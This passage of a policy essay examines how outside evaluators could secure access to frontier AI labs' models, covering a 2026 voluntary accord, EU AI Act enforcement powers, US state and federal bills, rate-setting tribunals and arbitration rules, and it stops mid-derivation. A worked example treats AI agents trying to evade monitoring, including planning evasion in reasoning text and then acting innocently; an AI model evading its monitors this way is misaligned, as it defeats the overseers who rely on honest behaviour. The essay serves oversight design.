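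The commitment to hire an auditor is weak because the company chooses the auditor, and the published commitments set no access level, publication rules or date for finishing the audit. A lab could meet the deadline by signing a demanding contract with METR, or one that lets an auditor read a few policy documents. The deadline gives evaluators a little leverage in December, because the labs must sign with an auditor by the end of the month, but an evaluator that holds out for better terms may lose the job to a firm that asks for less.

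The accord does not say who will enforce it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". By 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. If a lab and its auditor disagree about access, their contract governs the dispute. The board committee can review the lab's compliance with the accord, but it is part of the lab. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which could change how access disputes are settled if the new rules said who decides them.

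### The European Commission's powers, step by step

The EU's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises them. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. Most disagreements in the EU will therefore probably end in negotiation too, but the lab will be negotiating with a body that can compel it to comply.

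The first formal step is a request for information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a lab for the documents the Act requires it to keep, and for anything else the Commission needs to check the lab's compliance. The request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. A lab that sends incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine.

The AI Office can also get access to the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then evaluate the model to check whether the lab is complying with the Act, if the documents have not settled that question. It can also evaluate the model to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, without having to show that the documents were insufficient.

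Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which left it arguable whether evaluators could also get access to model weights. The Commission published a draft regulation to fill in the details in March 2026 and adopted the final version on 20 July. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August as the date the regulation entered into force.

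The adopted text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), kept the draft's broad access. The Commission can demand model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. Access may include every level that the lab's own employees have. The lab must not impose technical or other limits that materially hinder an appropriate evaluation. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline, and it can set minimum speeds so that a lab can't make testing very slow.

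The table compares the two versions. The draft column draws on PPC Land's account of the draft (2026) and on *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, which Uuk (2026) wrote for the Future of Life Institute.

| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Adopted, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and employee-level access | Included | Included |
| The lab's logs of the Commission's testing | Commission may have the lab disable and remove logging | Commission may have the lab disable logging |
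| Experts' declarations of interest | Not required | Required |
| Minimum time for the lab to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days |
| Minimum length of an evaluation | None | None |
| Duty to publish results | None | None |

One business association, AI & Partners, had objected that "employee-level" access would mean something different at each company, and wanted access limited to what was necessary and proportionate to the evaluation. The final text keeps the phrase but requires the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Like the central rule of AEF-1, this requirement is sensible but doesn't specify how much access is enough, though here the Commission decides.

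Uuk wanted the regulation to state that the Commission could test versions of a model without its safeguards as well as the released version. The final text doesn't mention these helpful-only versions. The Commission could still argue that it needs one to investigate systemic risk, because the lab must provide every element of the model needed for the evaluation. A lab that had never made such a version might reply that the Commission can demand access to a model but can't require the lab to train a new one.

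### Appointed experts

The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose them from a standing list, through a call for applications, through procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. These experts don't have to bargain with the lab, because they work under the Commission's access decision.

Evaluators with the most experience inside labs may find it hardest to qualify. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider their contracts with the lab concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. Such ties don't automatically exclude an evaluator. Uuk recommended treating past ties more leniently until August 2028, because so few people are qualified, and then tightening the rules. He also wanted to ban experts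 from joining AI companies for 12 months after an evaluation, so that nobody would write a favorable report in the hope of a job. The final regulation doesn't include this ban.

The lab can object to an expert and give its reasons, but it can't veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria, or if the expert fails to protect secrets. The rule protects the lab against a genuine conflict of interest without giving it the approval right that OpenAI has over Transluce's team.

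Turning off logging keeps the Commission's questions private from the lab but removes some protection against theft. The regulation allows this only to the extent needed to preserve the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

### Fines, restrictions and the courts

Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a lab that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the lab's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum is €900 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the lab its preliminary findings and give it a chance to answer in at most 50 pages, plus evidence.

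A large one-off fine may not get access quickly, because a lab close to releasing a profitable model might prefer to refuse, argue for months, and pay later. A daily penalty would put more pressure on it, but Uuk pointed out that the Act and the draft regulation mention periodic penalty payments without specifying when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. The final regulation doesn't specify this either.

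*Article 93* gives the European Commission a stronger threat. The Commission can ask a lab to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate, and ignoring the request can also lead to a fine. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be initial evidence that the lab has broken the Act, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. A refusal to share weights would probably not meet that test alone.

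Under Article 93, if a lab in talks with the Commission offers measures to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can also issue a decision making them binding. A lab could perhaps offer to let an outside evaluator monitor a dangerous model on stated terms. It is uncertain whether monitoring counts as "mitigation", but this is the closest the Act comes to letting a public authority give legal force to terms for a private evaluator.

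If the lab and the Commission disagree about access, the Commission decides. AI & Partners complained that the draft gave labs no way to contest access terms before they had to comply. The final regulation adds no separate appeal. A lab can ask for a longer deadline or challenge the decision in the EU courts under the EU's general rules. A challenge doesn't suspend the decision unless the court orders it. When the court reviews a fine, it can cancel, reduce or increase it.

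This arrangement is quick and enforceable, but the Commission chooses the terms of its own investigation, so it isn't a neutral third party. Apollo and OpenAI can't ask it to rule on a contract they negotiated, and Articles 91 to 93 give evaluators no right to start a case.

The powers also have gaps that matter for embedded evaluation. They cover models and documents but include no express right to interview staff. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A lab could cite that exclusion to deny the Commission access to a model it uses only internally, though the Commission could argue that heavy use inside a company is more than research.

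The other gap is publication of the Commission's findings. Uuk asked the Commission to publish summaries with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation doesn't require this, so the Commission could have complete access without telling the public what it found.

The Commission has a workable procedure for handling secrets in the files of a fine case. It can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a version with the secrets blacked out, and briefly describe each cut. If the company misses the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has one week to object. The Commission can then issue a reasoned decision and disclose the material after at least another week. These rules govern what others involved in a case may see, but a decider could use almost the same rules for an evaluator's report.

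### What the Code of Practice requires

The Act's formal powers concern the Commission's own evaluations. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for private evaluators. The Code is voluntary, and labs can show that they comply with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft committed to the Code, but Meta declined. The Commission takes a lab's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

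Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, evaluators should get "adequate" access, with examples that include activations, gradients, token probabilities, reasoning text and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. As written, this is white-box access, which is more than any leading lab had reported granting by June 2026. The Commission could not yet enforce the rules then, so it's too early to conclude that access will remain so limited in practice.

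Under one of the Code's two exemptions, a lab doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The exemption saves repeated work on minor updates, but two models with similar scores can behave differently.

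The other exemption applies if the lab can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. A lab could use it to avoid outside evaluation by refusing fair terms. Suppose it offers an evaluator three days of ordinary queries and demands a right to block the report. The evaluator declines, as do two others, and the lab tells the AI Office that it tried and nobody was available. To prevent this, the AI Office should not count an unreasonable offer as a reasonable effort, and it can use its power to request information to see what the lab offered.

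The Code gives evaluators better protection after a model is released. It requires signatories to give a suitable number of evaluators free access for continued monitoring (Samwald et al.). The lab may not retaliate over good-faith testing or publication, or delay findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. This time limit is one of the few existing rules that stop a lab from delaying a report indefinitely. But it covers only testing of models already on the market, so it would not help METR with an unreleased one.

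When a lab and a private evaluator disagree under the Code, the lab decides first. The AI Office can later conclude that the access was inadequate and that the lab has not shown compliance with the Act. The evaluator can alert the AI Office but has no formal standing. The Act gives "downstream providers", companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain, but it contains no similar provision for evaluators. The AI Office could fill much of this gap by taking on the role that national regulators play for researchers under the Digital Services Act.

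### American states and the bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside parties to assess them. When it releases a new frontier model, it must report how much outside evaluators were involved, but it can comply by reporting that they weren't. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

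SB 53 still gives evaluators some indirect help. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own published framework. If a lab's framework promised evaluators helpful-only models and four weeks of testing, the state could enforce that promise. A careful lab may therefore keep its framework vague.

The law also lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. This is stricter than a contract that lets a lab remove anything non-public, but it applies to the developer's own documents, not to an evaluator's report.

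New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The state revised it to follow California's law closely, but set a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and gave oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Neither state gives outside evaluators a right of access. The lab and the evaluator settle their own terms, and the state gets involved only if the lab breaks its disclosure duties.

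Three proposals in Congress would go much further, though none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the policy publication Transformer, reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The last column below is an inference from those powers, since a regulator that can block a release can usually insist on the access it needs to judge the model.

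| Proposal | Main addition | Who would probably decide on access |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations and a power to block models, without binding federal safety standards | The regulator, for its own evaluations |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator, which could withhold approval until it had enough access |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for some harms their models cause to others | The regulator, for its own embedded staff |

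Delay now favours the lab, and the MONITOR Act would reverse that. If the lab couldn't release the model without approval, it would lose sales every week the argument continued, which would give the regulator the stronger position. But a slow or overcautious regulator might hold up a safe model for months by asking for records it doesn't need, so the law would have to give the lab a quick way to challenge excessive requests.

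The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the disputes of autumn 2026 because it would put evaluators inside labs by law, but those evaluators would be the government's. METR, Apollo and Transluce would still need a lab's invitation unless the final text let the regulator appoint them or rule on their contracts. Most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and until then the lab and its evaluators would have to negotiate on their own.

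## How rate-setting tribunals fix terms between parties who must deal with each other

Courts and public boards already set the terms of private deals in several fields where one side controls something the other can't do without. Internet radio stations need recordings, and concert promoters need the right to have songs performed. A new telephone company must connect calls to the old company's customers, and a phone maker must use other companies' patents to build a 4G phone. If the owners could refuse or charge any price, they would have much the same power over these users as a lab has over an evaluator.

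The tribunals that settle these disputes share a basic design. The owner has a duty to deal, meaning it must let others use what it controls on some terms. The two sides can negotiate those terms first. If they fail to agree, a tribunal sets the terms, using a standard both sides knew when they were bargaining. Its main evidence is usually the terms that similar parties have agreed for similar rights.

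| Tribunal | Why the owner must deal | What starts a case | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Royalty Board | A statute licenses internet radio stations that pay | A five-year cycle | What a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree |
| ASCAP and BMI rate court | Antitrust settlements with the US government | A petition, if talks on a fee fail | A reasonable fee, based on fair market value |
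| US state utility commissions | The Telecommunications Act of 1996 | A petition between days 135 and 160 of the talks | Cost, plus a reasonable profit, without discrimination |
| English patent courts | The owner's promise to a standards body | A lawsuit by the owner or the user | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |

### Recordings on internet radio

An American internet radio station doesn't need a record company's permission to play its recordings. It only has to follow the rules of a statutory licence and pay the rate that the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges at the Library of Congress, sets for everyone. Before each five-year term, the judges give the two sides three months to negotiate, and they hold a trial for anyone who doesn't settle. They are supposed to rule at least 15 days before the old rates expire. To set the rate, they look at contracts that record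 companies have signed voluntarily with similar services and consider whether a station's broadcasts promote sales of recordings or replace them.

The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Digital Performance of Sound Recordings* (2026) covers commercial broadcasters from 2026 to 2030. Hypebot, a music industry site, gives the 2026 rate as $0.0028 each time one listener hears one recording, rising to $0.0031 by 2029. A station that plays 12 songs an hour to 10,000 online listeners would owe $336 for that hour. Hypebot calculates a rise of a third from the previous rate of $0.0021, but that rate had gone up with inflation since 2021, so the actual increase was smaller.

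The judges set the earlier royalty rate after a trial, but took the new one from a settlement between the broadcasters' trade association and SoundExchange, which collects the royalties. The Copyright Royalty Board (2026) announced the new rate in March, along with rules for three other groups, including educational webcasters and certain public radio stations. Even a tribunal with full power to decide may end up approving a deal, because both sides can guess roughly what it would order.

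### Songs at concerts

ASCAP and BMI license public performances on behalf of songwriters and music publishers, and each controls a little under half of the American market. Under their antitrust settlements, they must license anyone who applies. If they can't agree on a fee with an applicant, a federal trial court in New York, known as the rate court, sets one.

BMI has 90 days from a written application to quote a fee. The applicant can use BMI's songs during the negotiations and any trial, so BMI can't pressure it by withholding the music. Either side can ask the court for an interim fee, and the final fee applies from the date of the application. Backdating works here because the applicant can pay any difference between the two fees later. But an evaluator that wins access only after a model's release can no longer test the model before release.

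*Broadcast Music, Inc. v. North American Concert Promoters Association* shows how courts use comparable deals. The promoters had paid BMI an effective rate of 0.21 percent of ticket revenue under licences dating from 1998, until BMI ended that arrangement in 2013. For 2018 to 2022, BMI wanted 0.8 percent of a wider pool of revenue that included ticket fees and VIP packages, while the promoters offered between 0.21 and 0.275 percent of ticket revenue alone. After a five-week trial, the rate court chose 0.5 percent and accepted most of the wider pool. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, rejected both the rate and the wider pool in February 2026.

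A deal counts as comparable if it covers a similar right, involves similar parties in similar economic circumstances, and comes from a sufficiently competitive market. The trial judge had listed comparable rates from 0.21 to 0.54 percent and picked 0.5 without explaining how much weight each deal deserved. The appeals judges thought the closest comparisons were earlier deals that BMI and ASCAP had made with the same association. They excluded licences with independent promoters, who had less bargaining power and paid more. That left rates of 0.21, 0.27, 0.40 and possibly 0.63 percent, which the judges averaged in two ways:

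(0.21 + 0.27 + 0.40 + 0.63) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.38 percent

(2 × 0.21 + 2 × 0.27 + 0.40 + 0.63) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33 percent

The second calculation counts the BMI and ASCAP deals twice because they are the most comparable. The judges gave both results only as illustrations and sent the case back to the rate court. When BMI filed Judge Menashi's (2026) opinion with a petition to the US Supreme Court in August 2026, the amount the promoters owed for concerts in 2014 was still undetermined.

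The appeals judges admitted that no calculation could produce the one correct price. BMI and the promoters' association both have a lot of market power, and economic theory predicts only a range of possible prices when one powerful seller faces one powerful buyer. Relying on comparable deals is also partly circular, since BMI conceded that ASCAP's 2018 contract with the promoters reflected what the parties thought the rate judge would do.

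### Telephone networks

A new telephone company can't attract customers if those customers can't call people on the old company's network. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 therefore requires established local companies to connect with new competitors and rent parts of their networks to them. Section 252 of Title 47 of the U.S. Code sets out what happens when the two companies can't agree, and it is the most detailed of the four procedures.

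| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The newcomer asks the established company to negotiate |
| Any time | Either company may ask the state utility commission to mediate |
| Days 135 to 160 | Either may ask the commission to arbitrate the open issues |
| 25 days after that petition | Deadline for the other company's response |
| 9 months after day 0 | Deadline for the commission to decide every open issue |
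| 30 days after the companies submit the resulting agreement | The agreement takes effect if the commission has not rejected it |
| 10 days after approval | Deadline for the commission to make the agreement public |

A company gains little by stalling. If it withholds information, the commission can decide using the best information available. Refusing to cooperate with the commission counts as a failure to negotiate in good faith. If the commission does nothing, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) takes over the case. Either company can challenge the outcome in federal court.

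The commission sets prices from the cost of providing the connection, so it doesn't have to guess what the companies would have agreed to. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit holds that state commissions have no authority to implement section* reports that the FCC decides which parts of a network newcomers can rent by asking whether access is "necessary" and whether going without it would "impair" a competitor. The stricter "necessary" test applies to proprietary parts of the network. In 1999, the US Supreme Court rejected the FCC's first version of these tests, partly because the agency had not properly considered whether newcomers could get what they needed elsewhere.

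Once the commission has approved an agreement, any other newcomer can demand the same terms. The FCC originally let newcomers pick single terms from different agreements. In 2004, it began requiring them to take a whole agreement, because companies were reluctant to trade concessions if the next newcomer could claim one and give nothing back.

Justia's *NCCC v. Qwest* (2016) summarises a dispute over a whole set of terms. Qwest, an established company, and North County, a smaller competitor, signed agreements in 1997. When talks on replacing them failed, Qwest sued to force arbitration, and state commissions arbitrated new agreements in 2011. A federal appeals court ruled that the commissions had authority to do so because the 1997 contracts allowed Qwest to use the section 252 procedure. It then examined six provisions of the new agreements. A lab and an evaluator could similarly agree in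 their first contract to let a tribunal settle the terms of the next one.

### Patents that every phone needs

When a standards body adopts a technology such as 4G, companies that own essential patents could demand excessive royalties from every phone maker. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, therefore asks them to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. The promise is voluntary, but French law governs it and allows phone makers to rely on it even though they didn't sign it.

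The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another (Respondents) v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co*, from August 2020. Unwired Planet owned two patents that the trial court had found valid and essential, and Huawei had been using them without a licence. The trial judge, Colin Birss, was the first judge anywhere to set a fee for a worldwide patent licence, according to JUVE Patent's *UK Supreme Court sets new standards in global FRAND litigation*. Huawei objected that an English court could not set worldwide terms without its consent, and argued that it should get the same terms as Samsung.

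The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that an owner must offer fair terms to everyone but doesn't have to match the lowest price it has ever accepted. Simmons & Simmons' *Supreme Court upholds jurisdiction to set Global FRAND licence terms* (2020) explains that a company in Huawei's position must accept a worldwide licence on the court's terms or face a UK injunction. The threat works because few phone makers can afford to leave the British market. But FRAND cases have no statutory deadline, and Reddie & Grose's *Unwired Planet v Huawei* (2020) says the trials began in 2014.

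The patent owner Optis sued Apple in London in 2019. In 2021, the court ruled that Optis could have an injunction unless Apple promised to take a licence on the court's terms, which Apple did the following month, according to RPX's *UK Court of Appeal Issues $502M FRAND Judgment in Optis Case*. The last of six trials dealt with the price, according to a statement of facts filed with the UK Supreme Court. Some comparable licences gave only a lump sum, so the experts had to "unpack" them into a royalty per phone, and they disagreed about how to treat past and future sales.

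In 2023, the High Court ordered Apple to pay Optis $56.43 million plus interest. The Court of Appeal raised this in 2025 to $502 million plus interest, covering 2013 to 2027. McDermott's *UK Supreme Court Sets Aside Award in Optis v. Apple* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court unanimously set aside both figures on 2 December 2026. Claims Journal's *Apple Wins UK Court Ruling Overturning $502M Patent License Award to Optis* (2026) explains that the Court of Appeal had wrongly relied on Optis's licence with Google and wrongly held that a patent owner is entitled to the top of the range when several rates would be fair.

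The High Court judge made a procedural mistake. According to Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026), the judge invented a valuation method that the parties and their experts first saw in a draft of the judgment. The case now goes back to the High Court, and the licence may have expired by the time Apple learns what it costs. A tribunal for evaluator access could make the same mistakes, by relying on a single contract that looks similar or by designing its own test without letting either side's experts criticise it.

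Users can also start these cases. In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court allowed Tesla to challenge the terms of a licence to a pool of 5G patents from many owners (Monckton Chambers, *Tesla v InterDigital & Avanci*, 2026). The claim could go ahead even though the pool's operator had made no direct promise to a standards body (Solicitors Journal, *Tesla v InterDigital*, 2026).

### Labs have no duty to deal

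Each of these tribunals depends on the owner being unable to refuse to deal. A lab generally can refuse an evaluator, and even the EU's rules don't give METR or Apollo Research a right of access. A tribunal that could set fair terms would achieve little if the lab could hire a different evaluator after seeing the decision.

A legislature could create a duty to deal, as Congress did for telephone companies. An antitrust settlement like BMI's is a poor fit because the harm from a badly tested model has little to do with competition among evaluators.

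The patent system suggests a third way, in which the duty starts as a voluntary promise. A patent owner's written promise to ETSI names a standard of conduct that courts can interpret, and the owner benefits because its technology becomes part of a technical standard. Sam Altman's September pledge of "employee-like access" was also voluntary, but it was too vague for a court to apply, and Altman didn't make it to anyone who could clearly enforce it. Labs could give a written undertaking like the patent owner's to a government institute or a body like the AI Evaluator Forum, in return for permission to advertise their models as independently evaluated. The least cooperative labs would probably not sign, so these undertakings could complement a statute but not replace one.

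The duty would also need limits. Any qualifying telephone company can demand a connection, but a lab can't safely admit every group that calls itself an evaluator. A workable version would apply only to already vetted organisations and would cap how many can work inside a lab at once.

### Terms without a price

The Second Circuit told the rate court that it should normally adjust only the price of a licence and leave the industry's other terms alone. Drawing on contract theory, the judges reasoned that both sides want the non-price terms that make the deal most valuable overall, and that the stronger side uses the price to take a bigger share of that value. By this reasoning, a clause that harms one side more than it benefits the other is a mistake, whichever side has more power.

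The argument that a tribunal should set only the fee fails for evaluations by groups such as METR and Transluce, which charge labs no fee, because the tribunal would have nothing to decide. A lab in a strong position instead uses its power to get a shorter testing period, a broader right to redact, or control over which employees evaluators meet.

Access is also harder to compromise on than a royalty. If the right rate is 0.33 percent and a judge chooses 0.38, the promoters pay somewhat too much. If an evaluator needs six weeks to build and run a test and gets three, it may learn nothing. Splitting the difference is therefore risky. One way to discourage it is final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's proposal.

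Tribunals can decide more than a single rate, though. State commissions resolve telephone disputes issue by issue. In the Apple case, the Court of Appeal also ruled on licence terms other than the royalty, according to the UK Supreme Court (2026). Evaluations are difficult to handle this way because their terms affect each other, since deeper access usually leads to more arguments about redaction. A tribunal could rule on each issue and then check whether the evaluator could complete and report the evaluation under the combined terms.

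Comparable contracts are scarce and mostly secret. Secrecy is easier to deal with than scarcity because a tribunal can order the parties to produce their contracts and then keep them confidential. English patent judges already do this. Casemine's *One Test, Not Two* discusses a 2025 ruling on redacting other companies' licence terms from published judgments. A rule making each agreement public, like the one for telephone companies, would help more, but it would need an exception for security details.

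The bigger problem is that labs could refuse any of the existing contracts, so the contracts show what evaluators were willing to put up with. Apollo said the terms of its pilot at OpenAI fell short of its standards for a credible evaluation. If a tribunal treated the November contracts as fair market terms, it would make those shortcomings the norm. The contracts are better evidence of what is feasible. If one evaluator reads a model's raw reasoning for four months without a leak, the lab will have trouble arguing that another careful evaluator can't do so safely. But if no contract has yet included a particular kind of access, that is little evidence that such access would be unreasonable.

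More seriously, the willing buyer and willing seller test leaves out the public here. Suppose a lab wants a quick, favourable report and an evaluator badly wants to be invited back. They might agree to two weeks of testing and a right for the lab to block publication. A tribunal could predict that bargain perfectly and still fail the people whom a dangerous model would harm. U.S. telephone law has a partial remedy, because 47 U.S.C. § 252 lets a state commission reject an agreement that both companies want if it is against the public interest.

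### A standard for access

A statute or framework agreement could avoid the imaginary bargain by using a standard like this one:

> The lab must provide the minimum access needed to test a stated safety claim, in time for the result to affect the decisions that depend on that claim.

The lab's claim sets the scope of the evaluation. It has to be in writing, and it should be something the lab tells the public or a regulator, or relies on when deciding to use or release a model. To keep labs from avoiding testing by claiming nothing, the law or the lab's own published safety framework would have to supply a minimum set of claims.

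Access is sufficient if it would give a competent evaluator a good chance of discovering that the claim is false. This makes the standard more specific than AEF-1 or the EU regulation. For some claims, the tribunal can calculate it. Suppose a lab claims that something happens in fewer than one in N tasks. If the true rate is exactly one in N, the chance that a random sample of n tasks includes at least one case is:

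1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, n has to be about three times N. Other claims need expert judgment; for example, no formula shows how much fine-tuning is enough to rule out a hidden ability.

The word "least" protects the lab's secrets. The evaluator must first explain why it needs each item, and the lab can then propose something less intrusive that is about as likely to expose a false claim. As the US Supreme Court expected of the FCC, the tribunal should ask whether the evaluator could get the same evidence another way.

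Sometimes no safe form of access will be enough to test a claim. In that case, the lab could keep its secret but would have to withdraw the claim or weaken it to one the evaluator can test. This should make the duty easier for labs to accept, since a tribunal would rarely force them to hand over their most valuable information. However, if the law requires a lab to support a claim before it uses or releases a model, and the lab can't let anyone test that claim, it should not use or release the model.

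### How a tribunal would apply it

Suppose a lab has used a new model internally for two months, on several million tasks. It plans to release the model and tells the public that its agents tried to evade monitoring in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks. An evaluator wants to check this claim, but the two sides can't agree on terms.

| Term | Evaluator's request | Lab's offer | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
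| Transcripts of tasks | All of them | 3,000, which the lab selects | 30,000, which the evaluator draws at random |
| Raw reasoning text | Yes | No | Yes, for the sample, on the lab's computers |
| Activations | Yes | No | No |
| Training data | Yes | No | No |
| Staff | Private interviews with anyone | Written answers | Private interviews with the engineers who run the monitoring |
| Time | Ten weeks | Two weeks | Five weeks, ending before release |

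The formula determines the number of transcripts. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 26 percent chance of including at least one attempt, while 30,000 would have about a 95 percent chance. The evaluator has to draw the sample, because the calculation isn't valid if the lab chooses the transcripts. The tribunal excludes customer data because the claim doesn't concern it.

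The evaluator gets the reasoning text because an agent may write down a plan to avoid the monitor and then take steps that look innocent. It doesn't get activations, because the lab's claim is about what its agents did. It probably would get them if the lab had claimed that the model has no hidden ability to evade monitoring. The evaluator doesn't need training data to find out how often agents misbehaved, though the data might help explain why.

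The interviews are necessary because the sample can't include tasks that the lab never recorded. For example, an engineer may know that logging failed for a week. The tribunal limits the interviews to staff who would know about such gaps.

The tribunal sets the time by asking both sides' experts how long the work would take. They expect a screening program to flag about 3 percent of the transcripts, or 900. Two reviewers who can each read 30 a day would need three weeks. The tribunal adds a week for setup and another to check a sample of the unflagged transcripts, in case the program misses things.

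If the lab still thinks sharing 30,000 transcripts is too risky, it can weaken its claim. A random sample of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one case if the rate is one in 1,000, so the lab's original number of transcripts would be enough to test a claim ten times weaker. The lab could then decide whether the stronger claim is worth the extra access.

One evasion attempt in the sample wouldn't disprove the claim, because the true rate could still be below the limit, at one in 30,000 for example. It would justify drawing a larger sample, but that wouldn't help much if the reviewers can't recognise subtle attempts.

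Evaluators could fairly object that the standard covers only the dangers someone has thought to make a claim about. Some of the most useful discoveries may come from a casual conversation or an odd transcript unrelated to the question. The tribunal could reserve perhaps a fifth of the testing time for the evaluator to follow up anything that looks strange, within the access it already has. In the example, that would add about six working days. The lab would probably resist because it can't know in advance what the evaluator will look for, but the extra days would be useful for the same reason.

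## Choosing how the arbitrator decides: free compromise or one side's final offer

Even with a clear standard for access, an arbitrator will often face several defensible answers. For example, an evaluator may ask for eight weeks of testing and a lab may offer four, while experts disagree about whether the work takes five weeks or seven. The rules for choosing among these answers also affect the negotiations, because each side will pick its position with those rules in mind.

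### Splitting the difference

In conventional arbitration, the arbitrator can impose any award that seems right, whether or not either side proposed it. Critics have long worried that arbitrators settle near the midpoint of the two positions. If the parties expect this, neither wants to concede during talks, because every concession moves the midpoint towards the other side. The economist Carl Stevens wrote about this "chilling effect" in 1966, as Kritikos (2005) recounts in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*.

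Another economist, Henry Farber, later modelled the award as a weighted average:

award = w × (midpoint of the offers) + (1 − w) × (the arbitrator's own view)

Suppose w is one half and the arbitrator thinks six weeks is right. If the lab offers four weeks and the evaluator asks for eight, the midpoint and the award are both six. If the lab cuts its offer to two weeks, the midpoint falls to five and the award to five and a half, so the lab gains half a week by making a less reasonable offer. The evaluator can bring the award back to six by asking for ten, but the two sides are then eight weeks apart instead of four and probably less likely to settle. In Farber's model, w falls as the offers move apart, which limits how much a party can gain by exaggerating.

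An award near the midpoint doesn't prove that the arbitrator split the difference. If both sides expect an award of about six weeks, they may make offers equally far above and below it, as Dickinson (2004) notes in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*. The award then lands in the middle even if the arbitrator ignored both offers. *Reinterpreting Arbitration's Narcotic Effect* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) cites substantial evidence that arbitrators don't just split the difference. Kritikos describes a contrary argument by the historian Knut Borchardt about Germany in the late 1920s. Borchardt thought that unions made excessive wage demands, employers offered nothing, and arbitrators awarded about half, but his account of the period is controversial.

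An arbitrator in an access dispute might be more tempted than most to split the difference, because someone who doesn't know how long it takes to build and run a test has little to go on except the two offers. Technical knowledge and a precise standard would help, as would asking the arbitrator to write down a provisional answer before seeing either offer.

### How final offers work

Stevens proposed final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. An extreme offer will probably lose, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers. Major League Baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s.

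However, *Equilibrium Strategies for Final-Offer Arbitration* (Brams and Merrill, 1983) showed that the two offers don't meet in the middle. To see why, suppose the only issue is the number of weeks. The lab offers a and the evaluator asks for a larger number, b. Both are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Neither knows what number the arbitrator thinks is fair, but both know it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s.

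The arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer to their own figure, so the lab wins if that figure is below the midpoint of the offers. Call the probability of this F. The average award is:

a × F + b × (1 − F)

If the evaluator asks for slightly more, it gets the extra time whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1 − F. But the higher request also moves the midpoint up by half as much, so the evaluator loses more often, and losing costs it b − a weeks. Let f be the height of the bell curve at the midpoint. The gain and the loss balance when:

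1 − F = ½ × f × (b − a)

The lab makes the same calculation in the other direction:

F = ½ × f × (b − a)

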